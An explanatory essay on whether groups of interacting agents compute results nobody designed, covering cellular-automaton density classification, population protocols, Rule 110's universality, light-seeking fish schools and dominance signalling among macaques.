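# Unintended computation by groups of interacting agents

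## What would it mean for a group to compute something nobody designed?

A group of interacting agents computes when their exchanges turn information into a result, much as a calculator turns two numbers into a sum. Engineers build such groups on purpose, but computation is unintended when nobody specified the result, or nobody specified the method. Researchers have looked for unintended computation in insect colonies, markets, grids of simple simulated cells and, more recently, populations of language models that exchange messages. They disagree about which of these count as computation, partly because they use the term and related terms differently.

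The Soviet science fiction story *The Game* (Dneprov, 1961) is an early picture of a group that computes without knowing it. In the story, 1,400 young mathematicians sit in blocks on a stadium field. For hours, each of them receives binary numbers from a neighbour, does a small sum or cuts off some digits, and passes the result on according to a rule. One bored student leaves before the end. The next day the organiser, Professor Zarubin, tells the mathematicians that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian, though none of them knows Portuguese. The last word came out as gibberish, which Zarubin puts down to somebody leaving early or breaking the rules. The mathematicians had acted as the memory cells, adders, delay lines and switches of a Soviet computer, the Ural.

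Nobody on the grass knew what the group was doing, but Zarubin did, because he had written the translation program. He stored it with the Georgian delegation and gave the grammar to the Ukrainians and the dictionary to the Russians. So a computation can be designed even if the people carrying it out don't know what it is. In Dneprov's story, Zarubin uses the game to argue that machines cannot think, and a delegate replies that no single neuron has thoughts either. Whether a group could have a mind is a separate question from whether it computes, since the quality of the translation doesn't depend on whether the group has a mind.

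### Agents, states and functions

An agent here is a component that takes in information, may keep some of it, and acts on it. This broad definition includes the cells of a cellular automaton, which Mitchell (1998), in *Computation in Cellular Automata*, describes as a lattice of identical machines, each with a small set of possible states and a fixed pattern of connections to other cells. A rule table gives a cell's next state for every possible combination of states in its neighbourhood. In the simplest kind of automaton, each cell is either 0 or 1 and its neighbourhood is itself and the cells on either side, so the table has eight entries.

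Collective intelligence requires more than computation. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence*, a workshop report from the Santa Fe Institute, reserve the term for systems whose components have some agency, intelligence or ability to react of their own, and where this is central to what the whole achieves. At the same workshop, Jessica Flack, who studies collective computation in animal societies, pointed out that a group's computation can also produce a stupid result.

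A computation needs states, a rule that turns one state into the next, an input and an output. Wolpert and Korbel (2025) write in *What does it mean for a system to compute?* that the engineer of a purpose-built machine treats the initial state as the input and the final state, if there is one, as the output. A function is just the pairing of inputs with outputs, while an algorithm is a procedure for getting from one to the other. Many algorithms can compute the same function. For example, a clerk can find the winner of a vote by counting ballots one at a time, or by pairing off opposing ballots and seeing which side has some left over. For a group, we therefore have to establish both which function it computes and by what steps.

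### Ten agents and a majority

In a group of ten agents, each holds a choice, A or B. Seven start with A and three with B. At every tick, each agent looks at all ten choices and adopts the one that most agents hold, or keeps its own if the split is five to five. After one tick all ten hold A, a state of agreement called consensus, and repeating the rule changes nothing. If B had led at the start, all ten would have ended with B. Someone who arrives later and finds ten As can therefore tell which option was ahead at the beginning, although each agent only adopted the majority choice and none had the job of finding this out.

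The full list of what each of the ten agents holds is the micro-state, and there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 of these. The number of agents holding A is a macro-state, a summary with only eleven possible values. For example, 120 different micro-states share the macro-state "seven As". The rule that assigns each micro-state to its macro-state, here simple counting, is a coarse-graining. Millhouse and colleagues relate Flack's example of temperature, which summarises the energies of countless molecules in an informative statistic but drops the detail about each one.

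With these terms it is possible to say exactly when a system implements an abstract machine. Wolpert and Korbel write *g* for the rule of the abstract machine, *f* for what the physical system does, and φ for the encoding, which assigns to each abstract state *y* a set of system states, with no overlap between the sets. The decoding runs the other way. Leaving out their notation for time, the condition is

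*f*(φ(*y*)) ⊆ φ(*g*(*y*)).

If the system starts in any state that stands for *y* and runs, it must land in a state that stands for whatever the abstract machine would have reached from *y*. The ten agents meet this condition for an abstract machine whose states are the eleven counts and whose rule sends 6 and above to 10, sends 4 and below to 0, and leaves 5 unchanged. All 120 micro-states that stand for 7 go in one tick to the single micro-state that stands for 10, and the other counts also follow the rule.

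The example is unsatisfying, though, because collective computation is supposed to come from interactions among agents, and here every agent sees all ten choices and does the whole count by itself. Suppose instead that the agents stand in a ring and each follows the majority among itself and its two neighbours. If the three Bs stand well apart, each is outvoted and the ring is all A after one tick. If they stand together, each has another B beside it and stays B, so the ring remains at seven to three permanently. Of the 120 ways to place three Bs, 50 lead to ten As and the other 70 never do, because two Bs side by side are enough to block consensus.

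So on the ring the count alone no longer determines what happens next, and the ring does not implement the eleven-state machine. It is still of some use as a vote counter, because although it often fails to reach consensus, when it does reach one it always settles on the option that was ahead.

People often use "emergent" for anything a group does that its members do not, which makes the word too loose to help. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, gives it an exact sense. A macro-state is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule for the parts and the external conditions (in a closed deterministic system, just the starting state), but only by simulation, which means working through the steps in order. His main illustration is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a square grid. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive,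 and every other cell is dead at the next step. One pattern of five live cells, the R pentomino, grows wildly and throws off debris. Bedau writes that, as far as anyone knows, the only way to learn whether it grows forever is to run it and watch.

By this test, the ten agents who see everything show no weak emergence, since one count gives the result. Neither does the ring, because one can look for two Bs side by side instead of running the simulation. Yet the fully informed group plainly finds the majority, so computing and being weakly emergent are different properties, and a group may have one without the other. Bedau holds that weak emergence has nothing to do with human limits, since even a perfect calculator would have to simulate. Critics answer that "not derivable except by simulation" can only describe what somebody is able to know. A later paper, *Strengthening Weak Emergence*,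 reports this objection before defending a version of Bedau's view. The dispute has little bearing on whether a group computes.

### Forrest's definition

The modern form of the question dates from a conference at Los Alamos National Laboratory in May 1989. *Notes from the Emergent Computation '89 conference* (Yaeger, 1996) describes its theme as highly complex processes that arise from the cooperation of many simple ones. Stephanie Forrest organised the meeting and wrote the introduction to its proceedings, *Emergent computation* (1990). Her definition of emergent computation, which *Emergent Computation (Steph's defs)* (Hiebeler, 1990) copied out for a newsgroup on the philosophy of AI, has three parts. There must be a collection of agents, each following explicit instructions. Their interactions must form implicit global patterns, which she calls epiphenomena, meaning by-products that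 the instructions do not mention. And there must be "a natural interpretation of the epiphenomena as computations".

The group of ten fits Forrest's definition. The instructions are to follow the majority, the by-product is consensus, and the natural interpretation is that the consensus shows which option led early. The difficulty is that the definition gives no test for what is "natural". Two observers with different ideas of what is natural could look at the same ant colony and disagree about whether it computes.

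This mattered less to Forrest than it does to somebody studying ants. She disclaimed any "magical computational properties" and recommended emergent computation as a way of thinking about design that might lead to more robust and efficient machines. Hiebeler took her to imply that a strict definition is not particularly important, since each person has his own "truth" about what is emergent. That attitude is reasonable for an engineer, who picks the interpretation, builds the system, and checks whether the answers are right, but it is a poor one for anyone who claims to have found a computation that was already there. Langton (1990), also at Los Alamos, took up this second project in *Computation at the Edge of Chaos*, which begins from what would have to be true for computation to "emerge spontaneously", without an engineer.

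### Three ways to be undesigned

"Nobody designed it" can describe very different situations. In the mildest, someone specifies the function but leaves the method open. Crutchfield and Mitchell (1995), in *The evolution of emergent computation*, report that a simple evolutionary process can produce sophisticated ways for a decentralised system to process information. People chose the task, and the method came from selection among candidate rules. The claim that the group computes the function is fairly easy to check in this case, because researchers can score the group on the stated task.

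In other cases nobody specified the function or the method, but the result is useful to someone. Flack's example, again from Millhouse and colleagues, is a society of monkeys. A monkey needs to know whether it would win a fight with another, but it has seen only some of the group's past fights. Monkeys visibly signal subordination to those they take to be dominant. Together these signals form a network that pools what each monkey has seen, and on Flack's account the network shows relative dominance more accurately and robustly than one animal's experience could. The monkeys use it to avoid needless fights, and the most dominant ones can intervene in others' quarrels with more confidence. Evolution may well have favoured the signalling, but nobody set the group the task of estimating dominance.

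The hardest case is a group whose function and method nobody specified and whose result nobody uses. Ten agents who reach consensus unobserved would be an example. Abbott, in *If a tree casts a shadow is it telling the time?*, would deny that they compute, because he holds that physical processes are computations only when people use them to externalise thought. On his view, a tree's shadow is a clock only for someone who reads it as one. By contrast, Crutchfield (1994), in *The Calculi of Emergence*, speaks of observers who infer the computational capabilities embedded in natural processes, which suggests that the capabilities exist before anyone observes them. But he grants that detecting emerging complexity is inherently subjective.

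Part of this disagreement is about the word "compute". The ten agents end in the same state whether or not anyone observes them, and a user makes no difference to whether that state depends on the early majority. But a user can help fix the decoding, as the monkeys partly do by treating the signals as being about dominance. Wolpert and Korbel distinguish constructed computers, whose decoding an engineer fixes in advance, from non-constructed ones, whose decoding the investigator must infer or impose. Without a designer or a user, only the observer's choice favours one decoding over another, and some philosophers doubt that any system computes anything in particular under those conditions. An unused computation may still be real, but claiming that one exists requires much better evidence than claiming a useful one does.

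### Four strengths of claim

Writers on the subject also mix claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a group shows a pattern. The Game of Life has many patterns, such as the glider, a shape made of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. Ten agents that all hold A also form a pattern.

A stronger claim is that the group processes information, meaning that differences in the agents' starting states or inputs affect, through their interactions, what the group does later. Hordijk's *Dynamics, Emergent Computation, and Evolution in Cellular Automata* says on one slide that local interactions produce global patterns and that these patterns "give rise to global information processing", as in the spiral waves of gathering amoebae or the nest building of social insects. Moving from the first claim to the second requires evidence in each case. If the ten agents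 had a built-in bias toward A and drifted to it from any start, they would still end as ten As, but that result would carry no information about who led.

To say that the group computes a definite function is to say more again. It commits the speaker to a set of possible inputs, an output for each, and a fixed way of reading both off the agents. It also covers inputs that never occurred: the group would have ended with B if B had led. The ring shows the gap between this claim and the previous one. Its final state always carries some information about its start, but it does not compute the majority, because so many starts give no verdict. (It does compute some function, as any deterministic system does if one is content to call its own behaviour the function. The claim is interesting only when one can state the function without simply copying out what the system does.)

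The strongest claim is that the group can run arbitrary programs, as a general-purpose computer can. This holds for several cellular automata. John von Neumann designed the first, with 29 states per cell, and Mitchell notes that, given the right initial configuration, it can simulate any Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. In Life, the construction uses streams of gliders as signals, with a glider for 1 and a gap for 0. Gliders that collide can annihilate each other, which is enough to build a NOT gate, and one can assemble a whole computer from such gates. However, "Turing-complete" does not always mean the same thing. Wolpert and Korbel discuss idealised fluid flows that other researchers have proved Turing-complete, and find that, under the definition used in those proofs, one can learn from the flow whether a given program halts but not what its output is.

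A claim that a system can run arbitrary programs is also a claim about capacity, meaning what the system could compute if someone set it up correctly. Conway's proof for Life requires an unbounded grid and someone to place every gun and glider, and it gives no reason to think that a random scatter of live cells computes anything. The ten agents have only 1,024 joint states, too few to run arbitrary programs, but they find the majority whenever there is one, without anyone arranging them.

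## How can agents following local rules compute something together?

The ring of ten agents often missed the majority because each agent saw only its two neighbours, so two adjacent Bs could stay B forever. Other local rules do better, and researchers compare them on a standard problem called density classification. In this problem, a ring has *N* cells, each in state 0 or 1. All cells update at once by the same rule, which uses only the states of cells within a fixed distance, called the radius. All cells should end as 1 if more than half start as 1, and as 0 if fewer than half do. *N* is usually odd, to avoid ties.

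A computer that can count the 1s solves this problem immediately. Das, Mitchell and Crutchfield point out in *A Genetic Algorithm Discovers Particle-Based Computation in Cellular Automata* that counting requires memory that grows with the logarithm of *N*. Each cell on the ring has only one bit and sees only a few other cells.

### A rule that clears away islands

Letting each cell see more neighbors is not enough for the cells to work out which value is in the majority across the whole ring. In *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das (1998) tested a rule in which each cell takes the majority value among seven cells, itself and three on either side. The measured accuracy was zero on rings of 149, 599 and 999 cells. The rule removes small groups of cells that differ from their surroundings, but it cannot move the border between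 a long block of 1s and a long block of 0s, because four of the seven cells that each border cell counts, including itself, already have its value.

The rule that Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin published in 1978, known as GKL, also has radius 3 but is lopsided. Mendonça (2019), in *Simply modified GKL density classifiers that reach consensus faster*, writes it as a majority of three:

- a cell in state 0 takes the majority of itself, its left neighbour and the cell three places to its left;
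- a cell in state 1 takes the majority of itself, its right neighbour and the cell three places to its right.

Here is what the rule does to an island of six 1s in a sea of 0s, with dots for the 0s:

```
step 0   .111111.........
step 1   .11111.1........
step 2   .1111.1.1.......
step 3   .111.1.1.1......
step 4   .11.1.1.1.1.....
step 5   .1...1.1.1.1....
step 6   ........1.1.1...
step 7   ...........1.1..
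step 8   ..............1.
step 9   ................
```

The left border of the island does not move at first. The right border breaks up into a strip of alternating 1s and 0s, which widens by one cell a step in both directions. When the strip's left edge reaches the left border, 0s advance rightward through the strip at three cells a step and overtake its right edge. On a ring, if the stretch of 1s had been longer than the stretch of 0s, the right edge would have reached the fixed border first, from the other side, and the 1s would have taken over. Which edge arrives first therefore depends on which stretch is longer, though no single cell can measure either length.

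Mendonça reports that with 149 cells, the GKL rule classifies 81.5 per cent of random starts correctly and takes 86 steps on average. Each cell's starting state is set by a fair coin toss, so the two states are almost equally common, which is the hardest case. *Density Classification Quality of the Traffic-majority Rules* (2014) reports 97 per cent for the same rule, but its starts cover the range of densities, and most densities are far enough from one half to be easy to classify.

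Mendonça credits GKL's inventors with posing the density problem, but Crutchfield and colleagues say the inventors made the rule to study reliable computation, and that its ability to classify density was not the aim.

### Rules found by selection

Crutchfield and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find the rules they studied most closely. They chose the task but did not design the method the rules used to perform it. At radius 3, a rule table has 128 entries, so there are 2<sup>128</sup> possible rules, far too many to try. The algorithm started with 100 random tables and scored each on 100 starting configurations of a ring of 149 cells. It kept the best 20 and made the other 80 by splicing pairs of the best and occasionally flipping an entry. It repeated this process for 100 generations.

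Of 300 runs, 11 ended with rules that send nearly every start to the same state and are therefore right half the time. Another 280 ended with what the researchers call block-expanding rules. A typical one goes to all 0s unless the start contains a run of about seven adjacent 1s, in which case that run spreads until it fills the ring. Only nine runs found anything more sophisticated. (Das and colleagues, who used slightly different settings, count seven in 300.) Das and colleagues measured the accuracy of several rules on 10,000 coin-toss starts:

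| Rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of seven cells | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Block-expanding, evolved | 65.2% | 51.5% | 50.3% |
| Best evolved rule | 76.9% | 72.5% | 71.4% |
| GKL, designed by hand | 81.6% | 76.6% | 75.7% |

Block-expanding rules scored about 90 per cent on the starts used during evolution, which covered all densities evenly. They detected long blocks, which are more common when one state has a large majority. On a large ring, a block of seven appears by chance whichever state is in the majority, and accuracy drops to the level of random guessing. Anyone who had tested such a rule only on easy starts and small rings would have concluded that it computes the majority. Later searches found better rules than the best one in the table. Crutchfield and colleagues cite a search by Juillé and Pollack, who let the test starts evolve along with the rules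 and reached 86.3 per cent at 149 cells.

### How moving borders combine votes

To learn how the best evolved rule worked, the researchers blanked out every region with a simple repeating pattern (all 0s, all 1s, or alternating) and kept only the borders between regions. They use the word "particles" for borders that hold together as they move. The rule works much like GKL with left and right swapped. A border with 1s on its left and 0s on its right stands still. A border with 0s on its left and 1s on its right splits at once into two slow particles, which move apart at one cell a step with an alternating strip between them. When a slow particle hits a still border, the two merge into a fast particle that travels at three cells a step back towards the other slow particle. If it catches up, both vanish, leaving the region in a single state.

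Sometimes neither state wins outright. This happens, for example, when a stretch of *W* 0s is followed on its right by a stretch of *B* 1s, with a still border at each outer end, and neither stretch is more than twice as long as the other. Two slow particles start where the stretches meet and reach the left and right borders after *W* and *B* steps. Each collision sends a fast particle back inward, and the two fast particles meet and leave a new still border. Crutchfield and colleagues calculate from the particles' speeds that this border is 2(*B* − *W*) cells to the right of where the slow particles started. The collisions thus perform a subtraction whose result is the new border's position, and later collisions use that position.

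With *B* = 10 and *W* = 8, for instance, the new border lies four cells to the right, and the 18 cells that held ten 1s now hold twelve, so the surplus of 1s has grown from two to six. This helps settle which value prevails locally, but a small imbalance in one place can also grow until it outweighs a larger one elsewhere.

Crutchfield and colleagues tested whether particles explain how the cells compute an answer by building a model without cells. It contains only particles of zero width, with the observed speeds, collisions and starting frequencies. For the best rule, the model predicted an accuracy of 77.5 per cent, exactly the measured figure. For five of that rule's ancestors, the predictions were mostly within a few points, and the worst was 74.7 per cent against a measured 69.1. This is good evidence that the particles carry out the computation, though matching the average accuracy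 is a less demanding test than matching the answer for each starting configuration.

The particles also explain the mistakes. In one kind of error, the cells settle into blocks that don't reflect the initial majority. One run started with 48 per cent 1s, but after eight steps 65 cells were in blocks of 1s and only 44 in blocks of 0s. The particles then compared these lengths correctly, which produced the wrong answer. In the other kind, the blocks have the right totals but are arranged so that stretches of the majority state get cut off one by one. This second kind becomes more common as the ring grows.

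### Why no such rule is perfect

In 1995 Land and Belew proved that no two-state cellular automaton classifies density correctly on rings of every size. *Density classification on infinite lattices and trees*, by Bušić, Fatès and colleagues, gives a short proof that also covers rules involving chance. The next paragraph outlines the proof for a rule without chance.

Suppose a perfect rule exists, and that on some ring it changes the number of 1s in a single step. Take the case where the 1s are in the majority and their number rises. Cut the ring open, lay many copies of it end to end, and add just enough 0s to put the 1s narrowly in the minority. One step of the rule now adds at least one 1 in nearly every copy, since cells away from the seams have the same neighbours as before. With enough copies, this puts the 1s in the majority. A perfect rule must then lead to all 1s, which is the wrong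 answer because the 1s started in the minority. The other cases are similar, so a perfect rule can never change the number of 1s. But the task requires it to turn a bare majority of 1s into all 1s, so no perfect rule exists.

The proof does not rule out solutions under different conditions. In *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules*, Fukś found that applying two rules in sequence always gives the right answer. He first runs rule 184, under which each 1 moves one place to the right if that place is free, like a car on a one-lane road. This keeps the number of 1s fixed and rearranges them until no two minority cells are adjacent. He then switches to rule 232, the three-cell majority vote used in the ring of ten. This works because only blocks of adjacent minority cells could survive the vote, and none are left. However, as Crutchfield and colleagues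 note, a central clock must signal all the cells to switch. *Density Classification Quality of the Traffic-majority Rules* examines a version without the clock, in which each cell picks one of the two rules at random at every step. Its accuracy can be brought arbitrarily close to perfect, but more accurate versions are slower.

Local rules do not typically compute majority, and a group that reliably reaches agreement may be computing something trivial. In *Solving decision problems by distributed consensus with one-dimensional, binary, radius-2 cellular automata*, Ruivo, Balbi and colleagues (2025) examined all 4,294,967,296 rules of radius 2, treating mirror images and swaps of 0 and 1 as the same rule. They found 54,928 that reach consensus from every starting state on rings of 5 to 20 cells. Under 45,699 of these, all but at most seven starting states on any given ring lead to all 0s.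 The largest class, with 30,230 rules, only detects whether the ring contains a 0.

### Agents that meet at random

In a population protocol, a model due to Angluin and colleagues, agents meet in pairs and have no fixed place, unlike cells on a ring, which always keep the same neighbours. *Playing With Population Protocols* (2009) defines a protocol by a finite set of states, a starting state for each possible input, a table of what happens when agents in any two states meet, and a yes-or-no output for each state.

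Four states are enough for an exact majority. A and B are strong votes, and a and b are weak ones that give the same answer as their capital letters. Three kinds of meeting change something:

- A + B → a + b
- A + b → A + a
- B + a → B + b

Five agents, three of them starting with A and two with B, might meet like this:

| Meeting | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
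| Start | A | A | A | B | B |
| 1 and 4 | a | A | A | b | B |
| 1 and 5 | b | A | A | b | B |
| 2 and 5 | b | a | A | b | b |
| 1 and 3 | a | a | A | b | b |
| 3 and 4 | a | a | A | a | b |
| 3 and 5 | a | a | A | a | a |

After the third meeting, three of the five agents answer B, though A was ahead at the start. The protocol recovers because strong votes disappear only in opposing pairs, so strong As always outnumber strong Bs by one. Eventually the only strong vote left is an A, and it converts every weak b it meets. In a tie, all the strong votes cancel and the weak ones stay mixed.

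Here the population conserves the margin and still reaches consensus. Two-state cells on a ring cannot do both, because a cell's single bit has to serve as both its vote and its current answer. The protocol's extra, weak states let agents change their answers without changing the margin.

These computations can be slow. If *n* meetings among *n* agents count as one unit of time, a protocol with a fixed number of states needs time proportional to *n* to decide a majority. *Hardness of computing and approximating predicates and functions with leaderless population protocols* (2018) credits this result to Alistarh and colleagues. Giving the agents more memory can make them faster. *A stable majority population protocol using logarithmic time and states* (2020) describes a protocol that needs only logarithmic time, but the number of states must grow with the logarithm of *n*. Other protocols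 use fewer states but have a small chance of giving a wrong answer.

For population protocols, unlike most kinds of group, theorists know exactly which questions the agents can answer. *A time and space optimal stable population protocol solving exact majority* (2021) explains that with a fixed number of states, these are the semilinear predicates. Each predicate combines two sorts of condition using "and", "or" and "not". A threshold condition holds when a weighted sum of the counts exceeds a constant. Majority is an example, with weights +1 and −1. A remainder condition depends on the remainder after dividing such a sum by a fixed number. The simplest example is parity, whether a count is odd or even.

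*The computational power of population protocols* shows how agents can use a few simple rules to find out whether at least *k* of them have some property. Each agent with the property starts at level 1, and the others start at level 0. When two agents on the same level above 0 meet, one of them moves up a level. An agent can reach level *k* only if at least *k* agents had the property at the start. Once one does, the news spreads from agent to agent.

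No such population can compute whether the number of As is a power of two. A semilinear condition on a single count must eventually repeat at regular intervals, but the gaps between powers of two keep doubling. This limit applies to agents that have a fixed number of states and must be certain to reach the right answer eventually. It does not cover groups whose members can keep records that grow.

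### Running any program on Rule 110

Some local rules have no such limit on what they can compute. Rule 110 is a cellular automaton of radius 1. In each step, a 0 becomes 1 if its right neighbour is 1, a 1 becomes 0 if both neighbours are 1, and all other cells stay the same. According to Wolpert and Korbel, Stephen Wolfram argued that Rule 110 could run any program, given infinitely many cells, and Matthew Cook later proved it.

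From a typical start, the cells eventually settle into a background that repeats every 14 cells and every 7 steps, crossed by moving structures like the gliders in Life. Cook's proof, published in 2004, uses collisions between these structures to run a very simple kind of computer called a cyclic tag system. The system has a word made of 0s and 1s, and it cycles through a list of other words, one per step. At each step it deletes the first symbol of its word. If that symbol was a 1, it appends the current item of the list, and if it was a 0, it appends nothing. With the word 10 and the list 01, 1, the first step leaves 001 and the second leaves 01. With a suitable list, a cyclic tag system can imitate any Turing machine.

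A row of stationary gliders on the cells represents the word. An endless train of gliders comes from the right and repeats the list, while another comes from the left and turns newly appended symbols into stationary ones. A 1 at the front of the word lets the next item of the list through, and a 0 destroys it.

Like the computer in Life, this one works only from a carefully prepared start. The trains extend to infinity in both directions, and their spacing must be exact to the cell, because the result of a collision depends on how the gliders line up. The program is encoded in this arrangement, since Rule 110 is the same for every program. Crutchfield and colleagues say that the starting configuration for such constructions is typically very difficult to design, and that the constructions amount to using a massively parallel machine to imitate a serial one.

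Being able to compute anything is thus different from computing a particular function. Crutchfield and colleagues measured all 256 rules of radius 1 on density classification, and none did better than chance. Rule 110 cannot even keep every cell at 1, the answer for a majority of 1s, because it turns a cell to 0 when that cell and both its neighbors are 1. A person could write a majority-counting program in gliders and read the answer off other gliders, but that person would then have designed the computation. Wolpert and Korbel show that if a system is universal, one can pick any program and find a way of reading the system as running it. Calling a group universal therefore doesn't identify which function it computes, and the same is true of language-model agents with a large enough memory.

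### What the mechanisms need

These models have almost nothing in common except that information persists and travels in them, and small differences can lead to opposite outcomes. The information that persists can be stored outside the individual agents. In the four-state protocol the margin is stored in the agents' states, but on the ring it is stored partly in the position of a border, so an observer who examined the cells one at a time would not find it.

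The time agents need to pass information to each other sets a minimum time for the computation. In a ring of 149 cells, where each cell sees three cells on either side, information from the far side takes at least 25 steps to arrive, so a rule that settles sooner does so before every cell's vote can reach all the others. Random meetings can also spread information, without fixed routes, but an agent may have to wait a long time to meet the partner it needs.

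The response also has to be nonlinear, at least for a decision like majority. If each cell added up its neighbours' states and kept the last binary digit of the sum, its state at any later step would be the parity of some set of starting cells, and the majority of three or more cells is never a parity. If agents instead held ordinary numbers and averaged them whenever they met, they would all approach the share of 1s, but shares of 49 and 51 per cent would leave them in almost the same state. A majority decision needs a step that turns this small difference into opposite answers. In the models above, that step is the majority vote or the cancelling of opposed pairs.

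A group can compute without being resistant to noise. After the third meeting in the table of five agents, agent 3 holds the only strong vote left, which is the majority's margin. If it broke down at that point, one a and three bs would remain, and the wrong majority would stand. Rule 110 is even more fragile, since one stray glider can ruin the whole program. GKL was designed to remove disturbances, and on an infinite line it removes any finite island. But an island made by an error looks just like an island of real votes, so a rule that ignores small differences will sometimes get the majority wrong when the count is as close as 75 to 74.

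It is unsettled how well GKL tolerates continuing errors, according to Mendonça. Islands of the minority state are easier to remove in two dimensions. Bušić and colleagues prove that on an infinite grid, a majority vote among a cell and its neighbours to the north and east (Toom's rule) finds the more common state from any random start that favours one. The symmetrical vote among a cell and all four neighbours fails because a two-by-two square of 1s can survive among 0s. Exact results in an error-free model are therefore weak evidence that the same mechanism would work in an ant colony or a market, where members fail and signals get lost.

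### What universality does to prediction

Suppose a procedure could always correctly determine, for any finitely described starting state of Rule 110 and any short pattern of cells, whether that pattern would ever appear. Any program can be translated into gliders so that a certain pattern appears only if the program stops. The procedure would therefore determine, for every program, whether it stops.

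Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If one existed, somebody could write a program that applied it to the program's own text and then did the opposite, running forever if the prediction was "stops" and stopping if the prediction was "runs forever". The prediction would be wrong either way. So no general method can predict the long-run behaviour of Rule 110 or any other universal system. More knowledge of Rule 110 would not help, because the rule is already fully known.

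The result is limited in three ways. First, it concerns what will *ever* happen. The state after a thousand steps can always be found by running a thousand steps, and universality makes a shortcut that works for all starts unlikely but not impossible. Second, it concerns the set of all possible starts, so many individual starts can still be perfectly predictable. For example, a row of all 0s stays that way. Third, it requires unlimited room. A ring of 149 cells has 2<sup>149</sup> configurations, about 7 × 10<sup>44</sup>, so it must eventually repeat itself. In principle one could run it until it does, although no computer could do this for every start.

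Behaviour that is hard to predict also does not show that a computation is going on underneath. Rule 18 produces space-time pictures that look random. Crutchfield and colleagues filtered out its background, in which every other cell is 0, and found a single kind of particle that moves at random and vanishes when it meets another of its kind. They found no larger structure in the particles' movements.

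## Have groups without a designer been found to compute?

Researchers could score the rules on the ring because they had chosen the task. A school of fish has no assigned task, so anyone who claims that it computes needs another basis for judging which results are right.

Natural selection can provide a standard for failure. Larry Wright (1973) argued in *Functions* that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump, so a heart that thumps without pumping has failed. Use can also provide a standard. If people rely on a price as a forecast, the price can be wrong, even if nobody set up the market to make forecasts.

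### A school that finds the dark

In *Emergent Sensing of Complex Environments by Mobile Animal Groups*, Berdahl, Torney and colleagues (2013) studied how golden shiners, small freshwater fish that swim in schools, find the shade they prefer. As Princeton University's *The effective collective* (2013) describes the experiment, the researchers put between 1 and 256 fish in a tank under a moving pattern of light, bright at the edges and dark in the centre. They added small dark patches that drifted at random, so nearby shade was often misleading. Large schools followed the dark centre, but single fish and small groups failed to. According to National Geographic's *The real wisdom of the crowds*, the ability collapsed suddenly in schools below a certain size.

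Tracking software showed that a shiner swims faster in bright water and slower in dark water, but on its own does not necessarily turn towards the darker side. A single fish responds to the brightness where it is. Finding out which way is darker requires comparing the light in two places, which a school can do because its members are spread across both.

Berdahl explains the turn by comparing the school to a Segway, in a passage that Time's *Smart Fish* reports. If the left wheel turns slowly and the right wheel quickly, the vehicle swings left. In the same way, the fish on the dark side slow down, the fish on the bright side keep going, and the school swings towards the dark because its members stay together. Suppose, to simplify, that the school is a rigid row of width *w*, and that speed rises in a straight line with brightness, as it does in the model of Berdahl and colleagues. If *R*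 and *L* are the brightness at the right and left ends and *k* is a constant, the row turns left at the rate

*k*(*R* − *L*) / *w*.

Apart from the constant, this is the average slope of the light across the school. The input is a set of brightness levels at different places, and the output is a turn towards the darker side. The formula also suggests why size matters. A small dark patch at one end changes *R* − *L* by the same amount however wide the row is, so it affects the turn less as *w* grows. A steady slope keeps its effect because *R* − *L* grows with *w*. Real schools are not rigid and have a second mechanism, in which fish that slow down bunch together and the crowd attracts others.

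Puckett, Pokhrel and Giannini (2018), in *Collective gradient sensing in fish schools*, repeated the experiment with groups of 16, 32, 64 and 128 shiners, running five trials of five minutes at each size. They also tested rummy-nose tetras, an unrelated species. The shiners' accelerations followed the direction of their neighbours and showed no sign of following the slope of the light, which supports the claim that single shiners cannot sense it. The tetras' accelerations did follow the slope, and tetras found the dark better than shiners did.

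However, larger schools of shiners did no better than smaller ones, contrary to the original result. Puckett and colleagues suggest that their fish, which averaged 5.3 centimetres against 4.9 in the original, were slightly too big for a large school to fit inside the dark spot. The largest schools did perform close to the best that their area allowed. But the smaller schools had room to improve, so fish size can't easily explain why 64 shiners did no better than 16. The repeat also included no groups below 16, so it didn't test the sudden collapse that the original experiment found in small schools.

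Nobody designed the behaviour of a school of shiners, but selection may have favoured it. In *The evolution of distributed sensing and collective computation in animal populations*, Hein, Rosenthal and colleagues (2015) tested this idea in simulations based on data from schooling fish. Ispolatov (2016) explains in *Computing in fish schools* that three traits could evolve in the simulations: how far away an individual notices others, how fast it cruises, and how much it slows down when it finds food. Patches of food appeared and disappeared at random, and individuals that spent longer in them had more offspring.

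The populations evolved a way of searching together. Individuals spread out until some found a patch of food and slowed down, and others noticed the crowd and joined it. When the food ran out, they dispersed. An individual that ignored its neighbours did worse because it had to find every patch by itself. Selection in this model acts only on individuals, but it favours their rules because of what the group finds by following them. If shiners evolved in this way, a school that swims into bright water has made a mistake in Wright's sense. The model shows that this history is possible, but Ispolatov says its evolved traits still need to be compared with those of real animals.

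### Power among macaques

In Jessica Flack's example, pigtailed macaques pool what they know about one another's fighting ability by signalling. In *A Family of Algorithms for Computing Consensus about Node State*, Brush, Krakauer and Flack (2013) analysed four months of records from a captive group of 84 macaques, 48 of them mature. A macaque signals by silently baring its teeth to an opponent after a history of fights has led it to expect to lose. The opponent does not return the signal. In *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism*, Flack adds that the animals signal in peaceful moments, which makes the signal less likely to be mistaken for surrender in a single fight.

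*Collective Computation in Animal Fission-Fusion Dynamics* summarises Flack and David Krakauer's theory that individuals reduce their uncertainty by coarse-graining fast events. The result of a fight between two macaques can vary from day to day, but the direction of signalling between them seldom changes, so a macaque can plan around it.

The group supposedly computes a function that takes a history of fights and gives each animal a level of power, meaning how far the group agrees that the animal can win. Brush and colleagues tried seven ways of calculating power from the signals. One of the simplest multiplies the number of signals an animal received by the number of animals that sent them. An animal that received ten signals from each of ten others would score 1,000, and one that received a single signal from each of ten would score 100. They then compared the scores with separate records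 of about 1,000 fights, which showed how often the fighters asked an animal for support, how much aggression it used when it intervened, and how much it received in return.

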